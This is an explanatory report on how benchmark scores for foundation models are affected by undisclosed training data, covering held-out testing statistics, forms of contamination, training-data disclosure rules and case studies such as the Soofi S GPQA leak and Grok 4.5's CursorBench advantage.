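# Evaluating foundation models when their training data is undisclosed: curated tests, contamination checks and human ratings

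## What a held-out test measures and what it assumes

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on very broad data and used for many tasks. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In pre-training, the large first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a vast corpus, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses further examples, human judgments and practice tasks to turn the model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out work in many steps.

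A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability. Outsiders with grey-box access can see log-probabilities, while those with black-box access see only the output text. Neither kind of access reveals the training data. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, note that the leading commercial models expose little or no log-probability information, so most outside evaluators have to work from text alone.

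Evaluators compare models mainly on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, each with a reference answer or a grading rule, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. People use that percentage to estimate how well the model will do on questions that are not on the test. This inference is sound under conditions that statisticians worked out long ago, but foundation models rarely meet them.

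### The train/test split

A program that only stored its training examples could answer all of them correctly and still fail on new questions. To detect this, researchers split a dataset before training. They train the program on one part and score it on the other part, the held-out test.

A held-out test works like an opinion poll. If the test items are drawn at random from a distribution, or source, of items, and nothing about the model depends on which items were drawn, then the test items differ from future items from the same distribution only by chance. The share that the model gets right, written p̂, is then an unbiased estimate of p, its accuracy on the whole distribution, meaning that the errors would average out to zero over many such tests. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, express the condition as a requirement that the sample be fresh with respect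 to every model under evaluation.

One account traces held-out testing to Bell Labs in 1959, where Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people onto punch cards. After they failed to reproduce Woody Bledsoe's character-recognition results, he asked for the cards. He used 40 writers for training and the other 10 for testing, possibly the first train/test split, and got an error rate of about 60%. Chao Kong Chow then lowered the error rate to 41.7% on the same split. Because Bledsoe divided the data by writer, the test measured performance on the handwriting of people who weren't in the training set. If he had shuffled all the characters together, the training set would have included other samples from the test writers, and the same program might well have scored better.

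Held-out testing spread in the late 1980s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for shared speech datasets to grade the projects it funded, and in 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at UC Irvine, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) summarizes the resulting culture as letting builders do anything with the training set, ranking their models on the test set, and having them compete.

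### How precise a score is

Chance error in a test score has a known limit. If n items are independent draws from the distribution, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The left side is the probability that the measured accuracy misses the true accuracy by more than ε. Setting the right side to 0.05 gives a 95% margin of ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 1,000, this is √(3.69 / 2,000), or about 0.043, so the score is within 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy at least 95% of the time. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many items. Hardt and Recht's version multiplies the right side by the number of models. For 100 models, all fixed before the test, the margin that covers all of them at once is about 6.4 points on 1,000 items.

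Most evaluators who report a margin use one narrower than Hoeffding's. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, which is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) for right-or-wrong items. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. At 80% accuracy on 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.26 points and the interval is about ±2.5 points. The interval is narrower because it uses the observed accuracy (scores near 100% vary less than scores near 50%) and because it relies on the normal approximation, which is good for large n. Hoeffding's bound holds for any accuracy and any n.

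The approximation fails on small tests. *Position* (2025), which argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred items, gives as one example a tool-use test of 20 tasks, in which models spell out strings with 26 tools, one per letter. A model that passed all 20 would have a standard error of zero and so an interval of zero width, whereas Hoeffding's margin for 20 items is 30 points.

Test items that come in groups also provide less information than the same number of independent items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller computed a standard error of 1.34 points when he accounted for the grouping, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula, which ignores it.

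All these margins apply to a wider population of questions than the test contains. Miller explicitly treats the test questions as a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite pool. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on the fixed questions of the test, from "generalized accuracy", on the broader universe of similar questions. The simple interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed and the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency between attempts.

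### Three assumptions

Using a test score to predict how a model will perform in use assumes that the model did not see the test items during training, that the items represent the intended use, and that developers did not use the test to guide the model's development.

Bledsoe could be certain that his test items were unseen because he had divided the characters himself, but nobody outside the developer can be certain of this for a foundation model. Benchmark authors publish their questions on the web, often with the answers, and other people copy and discuss them there. Developers then pre-train models on much of the web, and they disclose little that would help outsiders check whether a model has seen the test items. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt says the main difference from the earlier era is that evaluators neither know nor control what training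 data the model saw.

A test set can represent the intended use only if someone can sample that use. A postal service that wants a machine to read addresses can take a random week of mail. Users bring a general assistant legal letters, homework, broken code and whatever else comes up, and no benchmark author drew questions from those requests. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compare benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to exhibit everything in the world. They argue that any test set is specific and finite, and so cannot stand for ability in general. Their objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures, and statistical precision does not answer it. MMLU, a popular benchmark, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions,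 enough for a Hoeffding margin of about one point, but that margin applies to the model's accuracy on questions like MMLU's, not to how well it drafts a contract.

The assumption about steering fails when developers look at test scores and then change the model. Richard Duda and Peter Hart warned in 1973 of "training on the testing data" through long series of refinements, and Hardt and Recht show how large the resulting error can be. In their example, k programs answer n yes-or-no test questions at random. A developer keeps the programs that score above 50% and combines their answers by majority vote. The combined program's true accuracy is still 50%, but its test score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows in proportion to √(k/n). For k programs fixed in advance, the largest gap between test score and true accuracy grows only in proportion to √(log k / n), which is far slower as k increases.

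Test sets have held up better in practice than this theory suggests. Popular ones go through tens of thousands of evaluations, and researchers have since built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by the original procedures. Every model was less accurate on the new images, but the models that had done better on the old set also did better on the new one, including recent models whose builders had had the most time to adapt to the old set. Hardt and Recht offer two partial explanations: models tend to get the same items wrong, and researchers act only on clear improvements, so less information leaks out of the test set than the worst case allows. It is unclear how far these results apply to foundation models. ImageNet researchers tuned their methods on a common training set, whereas today's developers also choose the training data, and can choose data that resemble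 the test without copying any of its items.

### Contamination and its forms

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's pre-training or post-training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) finds that researchers disagree on what counts as contamination. A test item that appeared in either stage, verbatim or altered, is an exposed item.

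A verbatim copy of a test item is the simplest form of contamination and the easiest to search for. Paraphrases are harder to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In one of their examples, a programming question asks for a function to flatten a nested list. The training corpus contained another function for the same job, with different names and a different procedure, so a search for matching strings would miss it.

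Translation hides the overlap even more thoroughly. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small open models on Arabic versions of MMLU test questions, mixed with ordinary English training data, then tested them in English. All four scored higher than counterparts that weren't trained on the Arabic questions. Mistral-7B rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, and Qwen3-1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%. These gains show that exposure to test questions in one language can raise scores in another. But the exposure was deliberate and concentrated, so the gains don't indicate much about the effect of translated questions that end up in a huge corpus by accident.

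The effect of contamination also depends on whether the training corpus contains only a test question or the question together with its answer, a distinction that Cheng and colleagues credit to earlier work by Jiang and others. The question alone can familiarise a model with the wording and subject of a test, while having both allows the model to recall the answer. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which partial copies of test examples, either masked or noisy, raised scores almost as much as clean training data from the same domain. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists solution fragments, discussion threads and synthetic data among the material that can remain after a developer deletes the exact questions.

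Some authors use "contamination" still more broadly. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) separates exposure to the item itself, in any wording or language, from four other routes to an unearned score: the document behind the item, a later event that settled its answer, a familiar question pattern, and an answer that the model finds during the test. Exposure counts as contamination in the narrow sense if keeping the item private would have prevented it. Keeping a medical test secret would not prevent exposure to the published case reports it was written from, because those reports are on the web.

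### How exposed items bias a score

Let α be the exposed fraction, the share of a test's items that are exposed. Let p be the model's accuracy on unseen items and q its accuracy on exposed ones. If the exposed items are otherwise no easier or harder than the rest, then on average

observed score = (1 − α)p + αq.

Suppose a model answers p = 60% of unexposed items and q = 95% of exposed items correctly, and a fraction α = 20% of the test items are exposed. The unexposed items contribute 0.8 × 60 = 48 points and the exposed items 0.2 × 95 = 19, so the model scores 67%. This is α(q − p) = 7 points above its accuracy on unexposed items.

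That expression does not include the number of items, so a larger test does not reduce the bias. On 1,000 items, the usual 95% interval around 67% runs from about 64% to 70% and already excludes the true 60%. On 100,000 items with the same exposed fraction, it would run from 66.7% to 67.3%. The larger test removes nearly all the chance error, which leaves an evaluator more confident in the wrong number. An evaluator also cannot recover p from the score alone, because a score of 67% fits a model with p = 67% and no exposure just as well.

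Someone who holds the training data can better test whether contamination affected a score. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) removed the items known to be contaminated from its tests, recomputed accuracy, and compared the result with the accuracy after each of 100 random removals of the same size. This comparison gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if contamination had made no difference. For one training mix on one test, none of the random removals lowered accuracy as far as removing the contaminated items did, so p < 0.01. A small p-value is evidence that an effect exists but doesn't measure its size, and the researchers judged that contamination had no major effect on their results overall.

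The value of q can also change during training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), a small Qwen model was trained early in the experiment on test items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It at first outscored a matching uncontaminated model, but its lead disappeared as training continued. Post-training could bring the lead back. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports similar forgetting, though the advantage on questions repeated 144 times remained statistically significant after much further training. A model can therefore show no effect of contamination at the end of pre-training and still have inflated scores in the version that the public uses.

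### When rankings survive

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but researchers put them on the internet and the field advanced anyway. He argues that this worked because the ranking of models was always the useful result, and absolute accuracy never carried over well even between similar datasets. The strongest evidence comes from ImageNot, a set of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. The main ImageNet-era architectures, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

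In those comparisons every model learned from the same training set, and the bias formula shows why that matters. If two models share the same α and q, the score still rises with p, so the better model stays ahead. True accuracies of 60% and 64% become scores of 67% and 70.2%, which narrows the gap from 4 points to 3.2. If only the weaker model has exposed items, it scores 67% while the stronger one scores 64%, and the ranking is wrong. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt likens the weaker model to a worse student who crammed for the exam. Hardt also warns that when a benchmark merges many tasks into one ranking, adding a few poor models to the comparison can change the order at the top.

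Contamination can distort rankings of foundation models unless the models had roughly equal exposure to the test data, or too little to matter. Judging this requires some knowledge of each model's training data.

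## What developers disclose, and how test questions reach training data

Outsiders know little about the training data of most leading models. Some developers publish a general description of it, and a few release the data itself. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine companies that publish no description, but its official form doesn't require enough detail to determine whether a particular test question was in a model's training data.

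### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run since 2023. It scores companies out of 100 based on which pieces of information, called indicators, they make public. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six.

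In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its data, including the top five sources for each acquisition method. Five more cover the data's size, its mix of languages and subject areas, and whether outsiders can access or replicate it. The index reports that companies tended to score poorly in both groups.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure, because the 2025 edition made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four low-scoring companies, xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26). The other nine averaged about 49. Some companies did disclose less, such as AI21 Labs, which reported the computing power behind its model in 2024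 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. The December 2025 edition is the latest on the Index's website.

Wan and colleagues found that no company, including IBM, adequately discloses the overlap between its training data and tests. This is the most important result for interpreting benchmark scores.

### The EU's training-data summaries

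The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including an open model, to publish a summary of the content used in pre-training and post-training. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

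Companies must use an official template to summarize their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) mentions scientific research as one use for the summaries, but their main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The Commission limited the required detail to protect trade secrets. The table compares the main requirements with the answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

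| Type of information | What the template requires | OpenAI's answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | Names of those that make up over 3% of the public data of their type, and a general description of the rest | Common Crawl, and a general description |
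| Scraped websites | Crawler names, dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026, and kinds of site but no domain names |
| User data | Whether the company used it, and from which products | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and unnamed internal and third-party models |

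Evaluators couldn't look up a test question in such a summary, because the template doesn't require details of specific works or the exact mix of sources. A full list of domains would show whether a crawler had taken a lot of text from a site that hosts benchmarks, but not which pages it took. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, comes in successive versions, and OpenAI doesn't specify which ones it used. If it did, evaluators could search those versions for test questions, but they still wouldn't know which pages had survived OpenAI's filters. The template also has no field where developers can report removing test questions. OpenAI mentions filtering for quality, safety, duplicates and personal information, but doesn't mention filtering out benchmarks.

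Companies were slow to publish even this much. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. On 24 August the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

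By early December the number of summaries had risen to 80, and another 46 models apparently lacked one, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Its top grades go to small developers such as Pleias, so the template does allow a good answer. The large companies' answers have been vaguer than the rules require. The Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) notes that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those who named Common Crawl didn't give the version.

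California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, and lets them give the number of data points as a general range. These summaries are no more useful for this purpose.

### Why developers keep the data private

Companies have a commercial reason for secrecy, because how they choose, clean and mix their data affects how good the model is, and a competitor could copy it. The European Commission accepted this argument when it decided not to require companies to disclose the exact mix. Stanford CRFM reports that, in the Index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. Disclosure is therefore compatible with running an AI business, though it may still hurt a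 company whose main product is the most capable model on the market.

Companies also withhold their sources because a published list is evidence for anyone who wants to sue over copyright. Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. The AI Accountability Lab noticed that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits appeared in the summaries it had read. Legal risk is a weak argument against a disclosure law, though, since one of the law's purposes is to help rights holders discover the use of their work.

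Privacy is the strongest objection to releasing all training data, which can include users' conversations and code. It is a reason to withhold those records, but not the names of public datasets.

None of these concerns prevents a company from searching its own data for test questions and publishing how many it found. Such a report would reveal almost nothing about the training recipe, the copyrighted works or the users. Outsiders would know more than they do now, although they would have to trust the company's search, and a search for matching text misses paraphrases and translations.

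### Open weights and open data

A company can release an "open-weight" model, one whose parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, and still keep its training data secret. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release open-weight models, and both scored in the bottom half of the Index. The parameters give a researcher at least grey-box access to the model, but no access to its training data.

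A few groups disclose more. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) single out the Allen Institute for AI (OLMo) and the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL (Apertus) for releasing their training data or the recipe for it, along with code and documentation. When the data itself is available, outsiders can search it for test questions directly, usually by looking for n-grams (short runs of words) that appear in both the test and the corpus.

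Droste and colleagues' own model, Soofi S, largely follows the same approach. A commercial licence covers its German newspaper archive, about 1.3% of the training mix, so the developers published only summary statistics for it. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), outsiders can reconstruct about 99% of the mix.

### How test questions get in

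Web crawls are the most obvious way for test questions to reach training data. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches web-scale corpora for test items. Its contamination rates for SQuAD, a reading test, range from 1.5% to 40.1% depending on the corpus. A developer who uses one of these corpora without filtering out the test items also trains on them.

Code repositories can also expose test answers, because many coding tests come from real software projects. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, are bugs and feature requests that programmers had already resolved in public repositories. Training data that includes a later copy of a repository may therefore contain the solution, even if the model's developer has removed every copy of the benchmark.

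Test questions can also reach training data through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the responses of a more capable one. IDC (2026) notes that Elon Musk acknowledged under oath that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok. If the first model memorised a test question, or if someone prompted it with one, its responses can pass the question or the answer on to the second model, even if the second developer never handled the benchmark. Developers using the EU template are asked to name the models that generated their synthetic data and link to those models' summaries, but the links lead only to more summaries of the same kind.

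Running a private test on a commercial model can also expose the questions, because they go to the developer's servers and may end up in the training data for the next version. OpenAI reports that it may train on interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding agent, unless users opt out. The risk to a particular test depends on the product, the contract and the settings.

Users don't always know what they are sending, either. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* describes a command-line version of Grok that copied users' whole codebases to cloud storage without asking. It would also have copied any private benchmark in those codebases. The article doesn't establish that xAI trained on the files.

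### The Cursor codebase in Grok 4.5

In July 2026, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released Grok 4.5, a model they had trained together. Cursor also runs a coding benchmark, CursorBench, which Epoch AI describes as an internal set of ambiguous, multi-file tasks from real sessions in Cursor's editor.

Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the model's training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, and that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor called the exact impact "unclear", left the score out of the announcement, and removed the snapshot from the data for future models. It has since published CursorBench 4.0, with new and longer tasks. The results table includes Grok 4.6 and 4.7 but not Grok 4.5.

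Training on a codebase can help a model on a test in at least two ways, even though the codebase isn't a copy of the test. If a task asks for a change to Cursor's software, the model may already know where the relevant code is. If the snapshot is more recent than the task, it may contain the finished change, which would be a bigger advantage than knowing the codebase. Cursor hasn't specified which of these applied.

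Keeping CursorBench internal didn't protect it, because the same company had the test and the code and took part in the training. Outsiders couldn't have discovered the problem on their own. Grok 4.5 does have an EU training-data summary, which Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* examines. The summary gives the largest size band for text, images, audio and video, and reports using all six categories of data source in the template, a description that would fit almost any training mix of that size.

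### Rephrased GPQA questions in Soofi S

Developers increasingly train on sets of questions and answers, some of which come from benchmarks. Many benchmarks have a training portion that anyone may use, and a developer can have a language model rephrase it to produce more training data. This is legitimate as long as the developer keeps the test portion out of training. *smollm3 evaluation datasets*, from the open developer Hugging Face, lists tests to filter out of its post-training data. The list includes GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of a set of graduate-level science questions.

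Soofi S's developers built the QA-base dataset by paraphrasing the training portions of 25 benchmarks in English and German. They used it in annealing, a late stage of pre-training that concentrates on high-quality data. Shortly after the model's release in July 2026, people examining the published dataset found paraphrased GPQA test questions in both languages, including questions from GPQA Diamond.

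Droste and colleagues traced the error to a label. GPQA has no training portion, but on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing datasets, all of its questions are under the default name "train". The software that assembled QA-base selected data by that name. Anyone else who downloads the benchmark could make the same mistake. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.eval_datasets.gpqa* also loads the test questions from "train", but correctly uses them to evaluate models. When the Soofi team audited the rest of QA-base, they found three more benchmarks that had been included because of similar labels, though they hadn't reported scores on any of those.

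The developers had tracked benchmark scores throughout annealing and seen nothing odd. GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the contaminated data came in. That gain of 11.1 points was within the range of other tests. Scores rose 18.3 points on HumanEval, a coding test, and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Because the model was also learning science from the rest of the data, measuring the effect of the contamination would take a second model trained without the GPQA questions. The original release had listed GPQA Diamond among the model's successes, with a lead of 9.6 points over an NVIDIA model of the same architecture, as The Decoder reported at the time.

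The team withdrew its GPQA results, recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison, and released a corrected dataset. It now checks each source against a list of approved training portions instead of relying on labels, and searches the final mix for n-grams from its tests. The approved list addresses the cause, but the n-gram search is less reliable at catching paraphrases like these. Rewriting can also remove a canary string, a unique marker that some benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find and exclude those files.

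Ellamind, a company in the consortium, tested the model on questions it had kept private and reported that the overall results held up. This is useful evidence, although it comes from one of the model's developers. Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, another member, argued that the incident shows the value of openness, because outsiders could find the problem only in public data. The facts support him on detection, since the developers' monitoring had missed the error and readers of the dataset caught it within days. If QA-base had been private, outsiders would have seen only a plausible score on a respected benchmark.

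## What searchable training data shows about overlap and inflated scores

A test question can be in a model's training data without raising the model's score. Overlap is fairly easy to count when the training text is open or the developer runs the search. Its effect on scores is harder to measure, and the best evidence comes from researchers who deliberately trained models on test questions.

### How an n-gram search works

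Most n-gram searches for test questions use an n between 8 and 13 words. Searchers first normalise the test and the training text so that trivial differences don't hide a match. *MiST* (2026), a report on training models for cybersecurity, ignores case, punctuation and spacing. The choice of n is a compromise because short n-grams match stock phrases in unrelated documents, while long ones miss a question if someone has changed a few words.

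Comparing every test item with every document would take far too long, so searches rely on an index of n-grams. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the developers indexed the 8-grams in their tests and checked each training document against that index. Indexing the training corpus instead takes more storage but lets people check new tests later.

A search for overlap also needs a rule for how much overlap to flag. *MiST* discards a training sample if it shares a single 13-gram with a test. Other researchers flag a test item if a large enough share of its n-grams occurs in the corpus.

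Suppose a test asks, "A train leaves Lyon at nine and travels 240 kilometres in three hours. What was its average speed in kilometres per hour?" The question has 22 words, and therefore 22 − 8 + 1 = 15 sequences of eight words (8-grams). If a web page has the same question with "noon" instead of "nine", six of the 8-grams include that word and don't match, while the other nine do, so the overlap is 60%. With 13-grams, four out of ten match, so the overlap is 40%. A page that asks for "the mean speed of a train that covers 240 km in three hours" has no overlap at either length, although it has the same answer.

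The last step is to compare the model's scores on flagged and unflagged items. Suppose the search flags 200 of a test's 1,000 items, and the model gets 90% of the flagged items right and 70% of the others. Its overall score is 74%, which falls to 70% without the flagged items, so the apparent inflation is 4 points. This is the bias α(q − p) from the formula for exposed items, with p estimated from the unflagged items. The estimate is right only if the search found all the exposed items and the flagged items were no easier than the rest to begin with.

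### What developers report

*Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models*, a survey by Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), traces the method of checking for shared word sequences to OpenAI's 2020 analysis of GPT-3. OpenAI looked for 13-word sequences that appeared in both its tests and the training data, and used shorter sequences, down to eight words, for tests with short items. Meta later grouped the test items for Llama 2 by how much they overlapped with the training data, counting those under 20% as clean and those over 80% as dirty.

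Developers have reached very different conclusions about the effect. OpenAI reported that contamination made very little difference to GPT-4's results. Meta estimated that it could have raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of everyday reasoning, as Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) recount in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*

Recent reports often give the share of training data that matched a test, which can look reassuringly small. *K2-Horizon*'s developers scanned their data for 208 benchmarks and found the highest rate, 0.026% of documents, in one of the post-training datasets. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also gives the share of test questions that were matched, which is the figure needed to find α. NVIDIA removed 20,671 post-training samples, only about 0.09% of the total, but they matched 1,808 test questions,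 or 6.0% of those it checked.

A search can also fail without anyone noticing. The first version of the tool in *Olmo 3* (2025) missed overlap with SQuAD v2 because of a preprocessing error and mishandled DROP's short questions about passages. Because Olmo's data is public, outsiders can repeat the search.

Anthropic filters test material, including images, out of its training corpus but accepts that some leakage is inevitable, according to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's abilities and risks. For the coding test SWE-bench, the company has Claude compare each of the model's solutions with the reference solution and score it from 0 to 1 for memorisation. This can catch copying that the filters missed, though a short fix may match the reference without having been copied.

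### Infini-gram mini and its bulletin

The largest open search covers 46 terabytes of public web data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this possible with a compressed index, described in *Infini-gram mini*, that takes up 44% as much space as the text. Their system checks every 50-character stretch of a question, moving forward one word at a time, and labels a question dirty if at least 80% of those stretches occur somewhere in the corpus.

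Infini-gram mini's public bulletin lists dirty rates for 24 core benchmarks. The table shows some of these rates for DCLM-baseline, a filtered dataset drawn from a decade of crawls up to 2022, and for the bulletin's three newest Common Crawl releases, from spring and early summer 2025.

| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | CC-2025-18 | CC-2025-21 | CC-2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (college-level knowledge) | 28.4% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
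| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 34.1% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 40.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.4% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

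The rate for GSM8K rose about a hundredfold from one crawl to the next and then fell by nine-tenths. Over the same crawls, the rate for MGSM, a multilingual test built from GSM8K problems, rose from 0.8% to 72.8% and then fell to 6.0%. One site that posted the whole test could cause such a jump, though the bulletin doesn't identify the source. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so its fall from 40.0% to 13.3% means a drop from 12 questions to 4.

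Most matches include the answer. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty questions in their original study. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the same format as the test. In a crawl from early 2025, the figure was 58%, and another 30.2% appeared without any answer. Between 1% and 3.1% were false positives, depending on the corpus. In one of these, "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a commonsense test, matched a line of unrelated dialogue.

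A low overlap rate is weaker evidence than a high one because the search can miss contamination. For SWE-bench, it checks the text of each task but not the code that solves it, which is in public repositories. HellaSwag's rate is 0.1% or less in all eight corpora on the bulletin, yet Meta estimated that contamination raised Llama 3's score on that test by up to 14 points. Meta searched a different corpus with a different matching rule, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

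### What a web crawl can show about a closed model

If a benchmark question appears in Common Crawl, it was on the public web by the date of that crawl, and any developer crawling the web could have collected it. The match doesn't show whether a particular developer kept the page, how many copies of the question survived filtering, or when in training the model saw them. If the developer doesn't name the Common Crawl version it used, as with GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether that version contained under 1% of GSM8K or three-quarters of it.

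Finding no match doesn't show that a closed model never trained on the test either, because no public index covers the developer's private sources. An evaluator can still use the bulletin to choose between tests. A high score on Humanity's Last Exam is less likely to come from crawled copies of the questions than a high score on MMLU.

### Paraphrases and translations

According to Singh's *LeakScale* (2026), Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that paraphrased and translated test items can get past string-matching filters and still lead a model to overfit the benchmark.

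More recently, Abbas and colleagues added Arabic translations of MMLU questions to models' training data. The gains on English MMLU grew with each increase in the share of the test they added, even though an English n-gram search would have found none of the Arabic questions. Results were mixed on XQuAD, a reading test that includes the relevant passage with each question. Two models improved, but Mistral-7B got much worse at full exposure. Memorising an answer probably helps less when the passage already contains it.

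Developers can search training data by meaning as well as by wording. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA used two similarity measures to find candidate matches and a language model to check each one. This takes more computing than string matching, and NVIDIA reports it only for post-training data, which is far smaller than a pre-training corpus.

### Why flagged items may be easier

Even if a search found every exposed item, the model might do better on the flagged items for reasons unrelated to exposure, such as the differences in difficulty, format and popularity that Singh lists. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, since specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer people copy them. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

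In the earlier example, the model got 90% of flagged items right and 70% of the others. If it would have got 85% of the flagged items right without having seen them, exposure added 0.2 × 5 = 1 point to its overall score, and the comparison overstated the inflation fourfold. If the flagged items were instead famously hard puzzles, the comparison would understate the inflation.

The unflagged items may not be a clean baseline either. Bordt and colleagues found that all the commonly used benchmarks they examined contain near-duplicate questions, or questions whose context reveals the answer to another question. Training on one item can therefore help a model answer a second that no search would flag.

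A developer can control for item difficulty by retraining without the matching text and testing both models on the same items. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) does this for a method of selecting training data. The researchers removed every row that shared a 13-gram with a test, 0.13% of the corpus, and trained new models with 1.34 billion parameters. The method's lead over random selection shrank from 4.13 points to 3.40. Their conclusion that this rules out contamination as the explanation is too strong, because a 13-gram search misses paraphrases. The result does make verbatim copies an unlikely explanation for most of the lead. Few groups could afford to repeat this with a frontier model.

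### Experiments that add test items on purpose

In a controlled exposure experiment, researchers choose which items a model trains on. They can then compare its performance on those items with that of a model that didn't train on them, or with its own performance on items left out of its training.

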